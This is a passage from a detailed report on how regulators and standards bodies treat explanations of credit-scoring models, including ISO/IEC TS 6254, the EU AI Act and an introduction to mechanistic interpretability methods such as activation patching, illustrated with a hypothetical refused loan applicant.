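| CFPB, Circular 2022-03 | Neither | Post-hoc explanations only approximate the model | Accurate reasons, and validation of any approximation | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
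| FINMA, Guidance 08/2024 | Neither | None | An understanding of what drives results, where a firm must justify decisions | Supervisory guidance |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, FSI paper 24 | Both | Inaccurate, unstable, hard to generalise, misleading, and without a known correct answer | Nothing of firms directly; proposes conditions that supervisors could set | The authors' own views |

In Britain, the request for guidance came before most of the evidence on explanation methods. According to ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2*, an independent review proposed a framework for explaining AI decisions in October 2017, and the government commissioned the guidance in April 2018. The main tests of LIME, SHAP and saliency maps came out later that year. By 2020 the ICO could draw on those tests, and it described the methods' faults more fully than NIST did in 2021.

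The ICO's *Annexe 3*, a table of explanation tools, notes that nobody has settled how to define LIME's neighbourhood and that small changes in the neighbourhood's scale can produce "greatly diverging explanations". It says that SHAP fills in missing features as if they were unrelated, and that SHAP's results can become unreliable after minimal changes to the model. It also notes that the choice of counterfactuals may seem arbitrary, because many different changes could reverse a decision.

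Two passages in the annexe are too generous to explanation methods. The first says SHAP's axioms guarantee the "consistency and accuracy" of its measurements, but the axioms only ensure that the attributions add up and behave consistently. The second recommends R², a measure of how closely one set of numbers tracks another, for judging a simple model that imitates a complex one. As Rudin argued about COMPAS, the imitation can score well and still give the wrong reasons.

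Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Rudin for the finding that explanations can be unfaithful, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola for the finding that they can be unstable. The criticism thus appeared in a paper written for supervisors seven years after the first of these studies. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues misdescribe LIME as giving higher weights to risk factors that produce outputs more similar to the original. LIME gives higher weights to altered copies of the case that are close to it. Read literally, their description would rank a factor highest if changing it made no difference to the output.

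They also summarise July 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which goes further towards making the methods a condition of approval. It suggests that insurers could deploy complex AI systems on condition that they also deploy tools "such as Shapley values or LIME", while recognising the limits of such tools. In its example of an explanation based on SHAP, a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. SHAP produces positive and negative amounts relative to an average customer, so someone has to convert them into percentages and drop the signs. A customer could easily conclude that a perfect driving record would cut the premium by 40%, which does not follow.

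FINMA avoided such problems by naming no method, but specific methods still entered Swiss practice. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary, connects FINMA's guidance with the FSI paper and advises banks to include "SHAP/LIME tests" in their independent reviews, even though it lists instability and inaccuracy among the methods' faults. A bank that follows this advice may come to think that its supervisor expects it to use the two methods.

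### What firms have to do

The ICO starts with the choice of model. Its *Task 3* tells organisations that process social or demographic data to prioritise readable models and avoid black boxes. It says the standards for justifying loan decisions "largely dictate" transparent systems. If a credit model uses location data from a phone, the organisation must record what the data is meant to reveal about the person. The bank would have had to record why a postcode belongs in a credit score, possibly before it used the model to refuse anyone.

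An organisation may still choose a black box if it has considered the risks and if explanation tools make the system explainable enough for the purpose. The ICO suggests making fidelity, its term for faithfulness, the main goal. The organisation should combine several tools, check that they closely approximate the system's behaviour, and tell the people affected that the explanation is incomplete. The ICO sets no threshold for a close approximation and gives no procedure for when tools give conflicting explanations, so a bank can complete the whole checklist using its own judgement.

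*Explaining decisions made with AI* is not a statutory code. The ICO says it is reviewing the guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which changed UK data protection law.

The CFPB took a stricter position, but only for a few years. In 2020 a CFPB official wrote that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" compatible with AI, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a law firm's note. The CFPB later added a disclaimer that this description was incomplete. In its 2022 circular, it told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence.

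In the circular's first endnote, the CFPB wrote that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The CFPB did not ban any method, but it made lenders responsible for proving that theirs worked. This is a demanding rule when researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness. A lender could validate a single letter reasonably well by changing the listed factors and rerunning the model, but validating a method for every applicant is much harder.

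On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the circular and other guidance documents, 67 in all according to the National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group. The center's entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) lists it as withdrawn. In the Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said that its new leadership wanted to keep only guidance that is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It did not dispute its earlier view of explanation methods, and it called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

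The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B remain in force after the withdrawal, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons. But the withdrawal removed the CFPB's explicit statement that a post-hoc explanation needs validation. A court could still infer that requirement from the words "factors actually considered or scored", but a lender that wants to skip validation now has an easier argument.

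FINMA's guidance mainly reports what it found at the firms it supervises. Results often could not be "understood, explained or reproduced". Firms concentrated on data protection and paid less attention to whether their models were correct, and only a few had independent experts review the whole development of a model. Where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA, the supervisor looked more closely at whether the firm understood what drove the results or how the application behaved under different conditions.

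Testing behaviour under different conditions is sound advice, and a bank can do it without explanation software. But FINMA's stated aim was to judge whether results were plausible and robust. The bank's letter was also plausible, so a reviewer who checked only for plausibility would probably have approved it.

### Whether to rule out post-hoc explanations

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider argued in *Explainable AI Policy* (2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, that regulators had been far too tolerant of after-the-fact estimates of how models work. Policymakers demand "explainability" without saying whether they mean a model that people can read or an estimate of how an unreadable one works, so companies can meet the demand with an estimate, which the paper calls a "guestimate". An unfaithful estimate can hide bias in the model or show bias that is not there, so a regulator who relies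 on it to check for discrimination may be looking at the wrong factors.

They do not propose a general ban. They are less concerned about post-hoc explanations in online advertising or web search, but they want policymakers to set "no-go" zones for uses that can seriously affect people, based on the type of use and its impact. For such uses, they also want governments to consider mandatory explainability standards, audits and certification.

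The demand to distinguish readable models from post-hoc explanations is sensible and would take regulators little effort to meet. The claim that a readable alternative always exists is weaker. Witzel and colleagues work for PolyML, a company whose method, Fiins, they present as the solution. They concede that ordinary readable models "all fail" at real-world sizes, so much of their case depends on Fiins, for which they offer a case study. The method selects a few informative features, usually three to seven, before anyone trains a model, so a regulator can know which facts the model can use. But a neural network with five inputs can still combine them in ways nobody can read, although it would be easier to test exhaustively.

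Their comparison of methods also supports a narrower ban than their title suggests. They rate LIME and SHAP as unsound but three other post-hoc methods, including exact Shapley values, as sound. They also rate counterfactuals as unsound, but a counterfactual states how different data would have changed the result, and a single run of the model can confirm that. A "no-go" zone for every post-hoc explanation would also exclude counterfactuals, which the CJEU later suggested using.

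Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue for tolerance, saying that explainability is a matter of degree and that a supervisor's answer will often be "yes, to a certain extent". Many rules on model risk are hard for complex models to meet if supervisors read them strictly. The rules are also strictest for the riskiest models, and a lack of explainability can itself make a model riskier, so the models that are hardest to explain can face the strictest explainability requirements. Banning these models could keep banks from managing risks and serving customers better.

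They therefore suggest that supervisors could grant a waiver to a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if its developer shows, in a variety of scenarios, that it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. The bank would then accept safeguards such as frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, closer human oversight and automatic shutoffs for extreme situations. Supervisors could also restrict models that calculate a bank's required capital to certain kinds of loan, or set a stricter minimum for the capital they calculate.

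This proposal is attractive because it replaces a requirement nobody can measure with several that a supervisor can check. A bank can show how many more defaults its complex model predicts, but not how faithful its explanations are. The proposal could also be stricter than it sounds. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the best black box beat a readable model by 1.7 percentage points, and a supervisor might well decide that this is not "significantly better". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't specify how large the gap must be. They also mention a Canadian report that questions whether complex models are always more accurate, as Rudin did.

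The safeguards mostly protect the bank and the financial system. If a model starts to mispredict defaults, monitoring can catch the problem before the bank loses much money. This does little for a refused applicant, because even an accurate, well-monitored model can come with a letter that gives the wrong reason. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that decisions that must be explained to customers call for a higher standard. They also suggest requiring several explanation methods instead of one. Because Krishna and colleagues found that such methods can disagree, this is useful only if the bank must report conflicting results and cannot pick the most convenient one.

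On loans, both papers would set stricter requirements for decisions about individual customers than for internal uses. They disagree about what to do when a complex model predicts better but nobody can validate its explanations. For refusal letters, the withdrawn CFPB circular had the better answer. It let lenders use any model and any method, as long as they could show that the reasons were accurate.

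### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. Several of its provisions concern explanations, but none mentions LIME, SHAP or any other method.

Article 13 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed. They must make the system transparent enough for deployers, such as banks, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider could read "where applicable" to mean that a system without this ability doesn't have to add it, and that the instructions can simply omit the description. Article 14, on human oversight, adds that the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking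 into account the interpretation tools available.

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a stronger requirement, quoted by Witzel and colleagues, that providers use "all technical means available", in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art, to make the output interpretable. The final Act omits this. The proposal would have put pressure on providers to use whatever methods the field generally accepted, and by 2023 that could easily have meant SHAP, regardless of the evidence of its faithfulness.

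Annex IV lists the technical documentation that a provider must prepare for the authorities. This documentation includes the general logic of the system, the main design choices and their rationale, what the system optimises for and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the output. Under these headings, a provider could file a table of SHAP values or the results of rerunning the system with changed inputs. Some researchers now propose filing evidence about a network's circuits. The annex does not rank these kinds of evidence or require a provider to show how faithful each one is.

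The refused applicant would rely on Article 86, which entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so the bank has to answer even if it bought the model. Unlike the GDPR's rules, Article 86 also covers final decisions that a loan officer makes with the help of a score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it has added less for fully automated refusals since the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.

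Article 86's phrase "clear and meaningful" is closer to NIST's second principle, that explanations be understandable, than to its third, that they be accurate. A court would hardly accept a false explanation as meaningful, and it could cite the CJEU's words "actually applied" from the GDPR case to reject one. But a bank cannot determine from Article 86 in advance how accurate its letters must be.

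### The delay and the missing standards

Most of these duties do not yet apply. The EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 (full title in Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Mondaq, a publisher of law-firm briefings. It postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also gives the December 2027 date. The obligations for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

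Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties of providers and deployers. But it depends on a system being high-risk, so an applicant would probably struggle to use it before December 2027. Until then, her best legal argument is under the GDPR, if the decision was fully automated.

The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, largely because the harmonised standards were late. CEN and CENELEC had combined logging, transparency and human oversight in a single project, prEN 18229-1, which was still a draft then. Their quality-management standard, EN 18286, is not a substitute for it. A transparency standard will have no legal effect until CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission cites it.

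A finished standard could specify what information providers must supply and in what form, which would make Article 13 much easier to apply. It is less likely to set a minimum score for faithfulness, because the committee would lack an agreed way to measure it, as NIST, the ICO and the CFPB did.

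## ISO/IEC TS 6254 on explainability (2021–2025)

While regulators decided what to ask of firms, SC 42, the international standards committee for AI, compiled a list of explanation methods. It published the list as TS 6254, a Technical Specification, which is a voluntary document on a subject still under development. The committee could describe methods without first deciding which are faithful. It also defined "explanation" broadly enough to include reasons that had no effect on the decision.

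ISO sells the full text of ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) for 204 Swiss francs. The free previews contain the table of contents, the introduction, all 30 definitions and the opening of the chapter on stakeholders, but not the descriptions of the methods.

### Four and a half years of drafting

SC 42 registered the project on 11 February 2021, when NIST's four principles were still a draft. The AI Standards Hub's entry for *Objectives and approaches for explainability of ML models and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2023) dates the committee draft to 16 June 2023. Voting and comments closed on 15 August (ISO/IEC, 2023). The document was due to be published by 11 November 2024, but the final draft dates from 3 March 2025 and the document came out on 5 September, almost ten months late.

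The slow pace gave the committee time to read the critics. Rudin's paper and Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test were more than two years old when the committee registered the project. Krishna and colleagues' study of disagreements and Bilodeau and colleagues' proof about SHAP had also been published by the time of the committee draft. If the specification contains little on faithfulness, that is not because the evidence came too late.

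Dansk Standard, the Danish national body, adopted the document four days after publication and gave it the status of "DS-information", according to the cover of its *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). The US followed with INCITS's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2026). Both are identical adoptions, which copy the text unchanged, so they bring it to more readers but add no evidence that the methods work.

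### A new word in the title and a new aim

As late as July 2024, the AI Standards Hub listed the project under a title that mentioned only explainability. Tracked changes left in the final ISO/IEC draft show an editor inserting "and interpretability".

ISO/IEC TS 6254 treats "explainability" and "interpretability" as names for one subject. Its introduction notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and chooses "explainability" as the umbrella term. It acknowledges that some people call the same concept interpretability and use explainability for something else, but it does not adopt their distinction. NIST does distinguish the two, so a bank that follows both bodies has to check which body a given sentence comes from. Including both words in the title makes the document easier to find, but it also lets a company cite an ISO/IEC specification on "interpretability" for methods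 that have little to do with what mechanistic interpretability researchers mean by the word.

The stated purpose also changed. In the original proposal, the overall goal of explainability was to "improve" the trustworthiness of AI systems, but in the published introduction the goal is to "evaluate" that trustworthiness. The new wording is better because a good explanation may well show that a system does not deserve trust.

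The original proposal mentioned laws only as one reason service providers might want explanations. The published introduction offers a "list of approaches that stakeholders can use to comply with regulatory requirements". It names no law, but the EU's AI Act may account for the change. The committee began work two months before the European Commission proposed the Act and finished about a year after it entered into force.

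Under ISO's drafting rules, the "can" in this promise expresses a possibility, whereas "should" would express a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. TS 6254 is also not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption that a firm complies with the AI Act. A US lender that picks a method from the list still has to give accurate reasons under Regulation B, whatever the method outputs.

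### Stakeholders, life cycle and properties

The committee gives three examples of what explainability can achieve: finding the causes of a wrong decision, making sure that the system decided for the right reasons, and strengthening confidence in the system. The first two require a faithful explanation, but the third does not. The bank's letter, which gave the applicant's income as the reason when her postcode was decisive, could strengthen her confidence unless someone reran the model and discovered the error.

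The chapter on stakeholders covers the objectives of ten groups, including developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", the people affected by a system's decisions. It gives the most detail on AI users, who want to be sure that a decision is appropriate and often have to justify their own actions to someone else. Its examples include a judge who wants to know how far to rely on a bail risk score and a doctor who is thinking of overruling an unusual diagnosis. The sections on auditors and AI subjects start on the same page as seven others, so neither can be long.

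The committee then goes through the life cycle of an AI system, from inception to retirement. For several stages, it distinguishes work on the "explainability component" from the use of explanations in work on the rest of the system. At the bank, checking whether the letters are correct would be the first kind of work, and using explanations to discover that the model penalises certain districts would be the second.

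A test of faithfulness would fit best in the section "Evaluation of the explainability component", on pages 11 to 13. An overview from iTeh, which sells the document, mentions evaluation methods in that section but no threshold. SC 42 could build on its 2020 Technical Report, TR 24028, which *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) quotes on the importance of measuring the quality of explanations. The report named three measures: continuity, consistency and selectivity. In the research literature, continuity usually means that similar cases get similar explanations, and selectivity means that deleting the top-ranked features changes the output sharply. Both measures resemble tests that later proved hard to interpret.

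The chapter on properties helps a firm specify what kind of explanation it needs. Its headings include the audience's expertise, the scope and depth of the information, and its form, such as numbers, pictures, text or examples. For the refusal letter, the bank might choose a short text about a single decision for a reader without technical training. None of the chapter's headings covers whether the explanation is correct.

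### The catalogue of methods

The catalogue fills about 25 pages, more than a third of the document. The examples in the table's last column are illustrations and do not come from the specification.

| Type of method | Headings in the contents list | Approximate length | Example for a credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Fine-grained evaluation; error analysis; analysis-oriented datasets; ablation; known trends | 3 pages | Counting wrong refusals separately for each district |
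| Post-hoc | Local; global | 9 pages | Estimating how much each fact in one application contributed to the score |
| Inherently interpretable | Legible models; meaningful models; models with explicit knowledge | 7 pages | Using a scorecard |
| Built into the architecture or task | Informative features; rich and auxiliary inputs; multi-step processing; rich outputs; rationale-based processing; rationale generation as auxiliary output | 4 pages | Training a model to write a reason along with each score |

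A short section on explaining data follows. The range includes both the readable models Rudin recommended and the post-hoc methods she wanted to replace. The headings do not rank one type above another, whereas the ICO told organisations that process social or demographic data to prioritise readable models. The last example in the table is probably the riskiest for an applicant, because a model can learn to write a convincing reason that played no part in the score.

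The free previews don't show whether the catalogue describes LIME or SHAP. The list of abbreviations includes neither, although it does include CEM, the contrastive explanations method, which looks for the few facts that must be present or absent for a decision to stand. This is only weak evidence that the catalogue leaves them out, because the contents list has just two headings for nine pages on post-hoc methods. SHAP does fit the committee's definition of a "feature-based explanation", which is one based on input features. The committee's example is a measure of how much each feature contributes to the output for a given case, which is what SHAP calculates.

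Ablation means removing part of a system and measuring what changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ablate the internal parts of a network, but engineers also ablate input features or whole components to see how much accuracy drops, and it is unclear from the heading which the committee meant. No heading refers to circuits, internal features or activation patching, which replaces one of a network's activations with one from another run.

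The definitions would still allow these methods. The committee defines an "interpretation" as what a person has when they understand the reasons for a decision, and it can come directly from observing the system. A researcher who understood a refusal by inspecting the network's activations would therefore have an interpretation, even without writing an explanation. The committee could add circuits to a later edition without changing its definitions.

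The committee also separates two meanings of "black box", a distinction that would be useful to a bank. From a "closed box", a program can obtain only the outputs, as with a model that a supplier runs on its own servers. An "opaque box" does not contain its criteria in an intelligible form. If a supplier publishes a model's millions of weights, the model is no longer a closed box, but it is still an opaque one.

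### What the annexes warn about

Annex A sets out the boundaries of explainability and its relation to other concepts. Annex B illustrates the properties of the methods over ten pages, and Annex C covers concerns and limitations in four. All three are informative, which in ISO's terms means they add no requirements.

The final draft lists the subheadings of Annex C. The first group covers human biases, such as confirmation bias, over-interpretation and "abhor a vacuum", which presumably means filling gaps in an explanation with guesses. The second covers "excessive persuasion", and the rest cover security, privacy and communication, including information overload.

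Krishna and colleagues' study of how people choose between explanations showed that these problems are real. But the headings all concern the people who receive an explanation or how they receive it, and none covers an explanation that misstates what the model did, changes between two nearly identical applicants or contradicts the result of another method. Those faults would remain even if every reader were careful and unbiased.

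An analyst searching the headings for a method's weaknesses would find mainly those of its users, although the text under "excessive persuasion" may well warn that a persuasive explanation can be false. NIST's report has a similar gap, since its main warning about misleading explanations is in a section on deliberate attacks.

### Rationales and justifications

The published text keeps the final draft's definitions. SC 42 defines explainability as the property that enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, and adds that "reasons are rationales or justifications". What the definition permits depends mostly on how rationales differ from justifications.

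A rationale for a single decision identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision from the possible outcomes, "without assumption on the set of causes" that affected the process. An explanation expresses either one in a way that humans can understand.

The committee's earlier vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defined explainability more narrowly, as the ability of a system to express "important factors influencing the AI system results". The European standards body ETSI reproduces this definition in *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025). TS 6254 takes several other definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 but replaces this one. Under the new definition, a justification does not have to give factors that are important or that influenced the result.

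The committee also defines "behavioural accuracy", which compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the system's actual decisions. "Faithfulness" is not among the 30 defined terms.

The refused loan shows how broad these definitions are. Suppose the rule "refuse anyone who earns less than €36,000", which matches 90 out of 100 of the model's decisions, comes from the bank's lending handbook. The model does not follow the handbook, but the applicant earns less than €36,000, so the bank writes that her income is too low.

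| Term | What it requires | The letter about income |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Information sufficient to choose the decision | Her income is sufficient for a refusal under the handbook's rule |
| Explanation | A rationale or justification that humans can understand | She understands the letter |
| Behavioural accuracy | A match between the explanation's outcomes and the system's decisions | The rule matches 90 decisions out of 100 |

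The letter is still unfaithful. In the analyst's two reruns, the model still refused her when her income was higher but accepted her when her postcode was different. The handbook's rule predicts the opposite in both cases.

An unfaithful explanation can pass even if "sufficient" is read more strictly, as sufficient for this particular model. The letter would fail that reading, because the model accepts her with the same income and a different postcode. But suppose the bank's system refuses everyone from certain districts, then checks the remaining applicants for missed payments. The applicant lives in one of those districts and has also missed a payment. The missed payment would have been sufficient for a refusal, but the system never checked it. If the letter names the missed payment, she may spend two years repairing her credit record and then be refused again because of her address.

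Even the definition of a rationale is easy to meet, because it sets no minimum size for a cause's effect. Income was almost irrelevant to the applicant's result, since another €10,000 would have changed the score by only 3 points. The bank's lawyers could still argue that income was one of the causes that affected the process.

Behavioural accuracy could support a better test if someone specified which cases to compare. The committee defines a decision as whatever the system produces for a given input, so the result of a rerun with altered facts arguably counts as one. The income rule is wrong on both of the analyst's reruns. But the definition of behavioural accuracy does not mention altered cases, and it requires only "adequacy" between outcomes and decisions, without setting a limit on mismatches.

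The chapter on stakeholders does mention faithfulness, but as something a firm may trade away. The passage concerns end users, such as someone "applying for a loan", an example the committee gives earlier. Several paths may lead from the input to the output, and an explanation can concentrate on those the user controls. This is reasonable as long as the chosen paths affected the output. If the applicant's postcode and her short time in her job both lowered her score, a letter that mentioned only the job would be incomplete, but true and more useful to her. The committee goes further, though, and allows an explanation to "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings, with no apparent limit on how much faithfulness may be lost.

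### Why the committee might want such a broad definition

The best reason for the broad definition is that it lets people identify an explanation first and test its quality afterwards. If only faithful accounts counted, nobody could decide whether LIME's output was an explanation until researchers agreed on how to measure faithfulness, and the committee would have had almost nothing to list for large neural networks. NIST made the same separation by attaching no measure of quality to its first principle.

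Justifications are also useful in their own right. In one of the committee's examples, a doctor has to tell a patient about a serious illness. The patient needs to hear the medical grounds for the diagnosis, such as a scan and a blood test, and would gain little from learning which pixels affected the network's output. The doctor can check those grounds independently of the model. Similarly, a loan officer may want to know whether the bank's policy supports a refusal, regardless of how the model produced its output.

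The argument is much weaker for the applicant, because she cannot check the decision independently and the law entitles her to something closer to a rationale. An approach that yields only a justification cannot satisfy Regulation B or the CJEU's judgment, even though the introduction describes the catalogue as a list of ways to comply with regulation.

The distinction between a rationale and a justification could still help regulators. A supervisor could require every refusal letter to express a rationale in the sense of TS 6254 and to name the causes with the largest effect, which would be clearer than asking for "explainability". The weakness is that "explanation" covers both, so a bank can truthfully claim that it provides explanations as ISO/IEC define them without disclosing which kind. The committee could have kept its broad definition and asked anyone who cites it to state which of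 the two they mean.

### Whether other standards set a pass mark

The AI Act gives committees little help in setting a minimum score. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an analysis that found the Act's provisions so abstract that it is hard to derive specific metrics from them. No finished standard in this comparison appears to set a minimum score for faithfulness.

The German standards body DIN gave the subject more prominence than SC 42 did. DIN's free guide to explainability, *Life Cycle Processes and Quality Requirements* (DIN SPEC 92001-3, 2023), came out two years before TS 6254 and refers to it. The guide's contents list includes "Fidelity and accuracy", "Stability and consistency" and "Explanation validation", so a reader can see at once that explanations may be wrong. But DIN states that the guide "is not a requirements specification"; it is meant as a basis for others to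 formulate requirements.

DIN's newest document in this area, *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026), focuses on disclosure. It is built around eight guiding questions, such as what information to provide, who should provide it and who should receive it. One worked example applies the questions to the AI Act's transparency requirements for high-risk systems. The contents list mentions explainability only in an annex on supporting concepts. This fits NIST's 2024 view that disclosures were closer to ready for standardisation than explanation techniques were.

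IEEE 2894 is a guide to the architecture of explainable AI, and guides in IEEE's system suggest approaches without requiring them. IEEE 2894 covers types of method, where each applies and how to evaluate performance (IEEE, 2024). Its published scope includes "measurable solutions" for evaluating explainability, which sounds closer to a test, but there is no threshold in the published summaries.

The ETSI specification does contain requirements. A developer must document the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, where its data comes from, what role each data source plays and who is liable for errors. ETSI recommends two measures of accuracy, precision and recall, and illustrates them with a program that looks for dogs among twelve dogs and ten cats. The program labels eight animals as dogs, and five of them are dogs, so its precision is 5/8 (62.5%) and its recall is 5/12 (about 42%).

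Both measures concern the system's decisions, so the bank could publish excellent figures for predicting defaults and still give the wrong reason in every letter. ETSI also lets the developer set the required level of accuracy. Its section on explanation methods is about a page long and describes a few approaches but requires none of them.

Unlike TS 6254, standards for road vehicles start from the results that a manufacturer must achieve, and they do not prescribe methods. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi et al., 2026) found this in a comparison of four safety documents. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800, treats explainability as a safety-related property. It calls for causal evidence and lists counterfactual analysis among its techniques, so a justification, as TS 6254 uses the term, would not be enough. Turning such a requirement into a test still takes interpretation, and Priyadershi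 and colleagues note two choices that they had to make themselves.

The IEEE P2976 project comes closest to a pass mark. It would set requirements that a system must meet to be "recognized as explainable", with separate classes for partially and fully explainable systems. According to the original authorisation, IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), one reason for the project was that many products were already claimed to be explainable. The applicants described NIST's draft of the four principles as less technical and not a formal standard.

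IEEE authorised P2976 on 10 February 2021, one day before SC 42 registered TS 6254, and the working group expected to finish in July 2024. The standard was still unfinished in November 2025, when IEEE renewed the authorisation under a new title, *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). SC 42 had published TS 6254, its list of methods, two months earlier. The difference suggests that agreeing on what a system must do to count as explainable is harder than agreeing on a list of methods. But this is only one pair of projects, and a shortage of volunteers may also have delayed P2976, since IEEE expected only about 20 people to work on it.

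## Mechanistic interpretability and the reliability of its findings (2020–2026)

TS 6254 has no heading for circuits or internal features, although researchers had been publishing on both for five years when it came out. LIME and SHAP change a model's input and record the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also change the network's internal activations, so they can test a claim about how it turns the input into the output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a study as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internal parts and backs its claims with interventions.

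The modern field took shape in 2020, when Olah and colleagues described image-recognition networks as features connected by circuits. Researchers soon turned to language models, and by mid-2024 they could extract internal features from models with billions of parameters. Most research still concerns language models. The loan examples below are illustrations and assume that the bank's credit model is a neural network.

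### Internal features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. Each neuron supplies one number in a list. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one concept. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

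Researchers try to recover these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first:

1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands or even millions.
3. Collect the passages that activate a given pattern most strongly, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common.
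4. Strengthen or suppress the pattern in the original network, and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

In its standard form, the training in step 2 minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the list of activations, D is the dictionary and z holds the strength of each pattern. The first term is the error in reconstructing h. The second adds up the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active patterns and a worse reconstruction, so the researcher's choice of λ affects which features appear, much as the width σ affects a LIME explanation.

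The label from step 3 can be plausible and still wrong about what the pattern does. Only step 4 tests whether the network uses the pattern in the way the label suggests, so researchers who skip it have described some text passages but have no evidence about the computation. The word "feature" adds to the confusion because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out, researchers use it both for the pattern inside the network and for the thing in the world that the pattern represents.

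### A circuit in a small language model

The best-known circuit completes repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, a language model should predict C, because C followed B the first time. In a small two-layer model, two attention heads do this together. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another.

The first head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C carries the information "after B". When the model reaches the second B, the other head, called an induction head, attends to the position marked "after B". That position holds C, so the head makes C more likely as the next token.

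Researchers tested this account by switching heads off, which damaged the small model's ability to learn from context. Induction heads also appear abruptly during training, just as that ability improves sharply. Both results support the account for small models. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, though Barez and colleagues report that the core principle stays the same.

### Activation patching, step by step

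Switching a component off is a crude test, because it may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Activation patching instead replaces the component's activation with one the network produced on a different input.

The refused applicant scored 571 points, and the same application with a different postcode scored 618. Suppose the analyst suspects that the difference comes from an internal feature that seems to represent the neighbourhood. By convention, the run whose behaviour the analyst tries to restore is called "clean" and the other "corrupted". Here the clean run uses the changed postcode, and the corrupted run is the applicant's real application, even though nothing is wrong with it.

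1. Run the model on the application with the other postcode, and store all its activations. The score is 618.
2. Run it on her real application. The score is 571.
3. Run her real application again, but overwrite the neighbourhood feature with its stored value from step 1, and let the rest of the network continue as usual. The score is now 609.
4. Subtract the corrupted result from the patched result: 609 − 571 = 38.

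Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write this score for a component k as

Δ(k) = F(patched run) − F(corrupted run)

where F is whatever the researcher measures, which in this case is the credit score. The postcode makes a difference of 47 points, and patching this one feature restores 38 of them. The analyst then repeats steps 3 and 4 for other components.

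| Component patched | Score after patching | Patching score |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood feature | 609 | 38 |
| Component that combines neighbourhood with job history | 583 | 12 |
| Income feature | 571 | 0 |

The first two patching scores add up to 50, more than the whole difference, because the second component receives part of its input from the first and their effects overlap. Unlike SHAP values, patching scores do not have to add up to the whole difference.

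The result for income is zero because both applications state the same income, so the income feature has the same value in both runs and patching it changes nothing. This doesn't show whether the model uses income. Testing that requires a pair of applications with different incomes. Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two inputs, so Lan and colleagues advise researchers to try several kinds of corrupted input and report how much the results vary.

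Barez and colleagues define the score the other way round, putting corrupted activations into the original run and measuring how much the result falls. The two versions can disagree completely. Suppose two components both carry the effect of the postcode, and either is enough on its own. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings back all 47 points, so both look decisive, but corrupting either one in the original run changes nothing because the other still carries the effect, so neither seems to matter. A report that gives only "the patching score" therefore omits which of these two effects was measured.

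A large network has too many connections to patch one at a time, so researchers often use gradients to estimate all the scores at once. This takes two runs forward through the network and one backward. The method approximates the network as linear near the original run, so it can miss effects that arise only when several components act together.

### Testing a whole circuit

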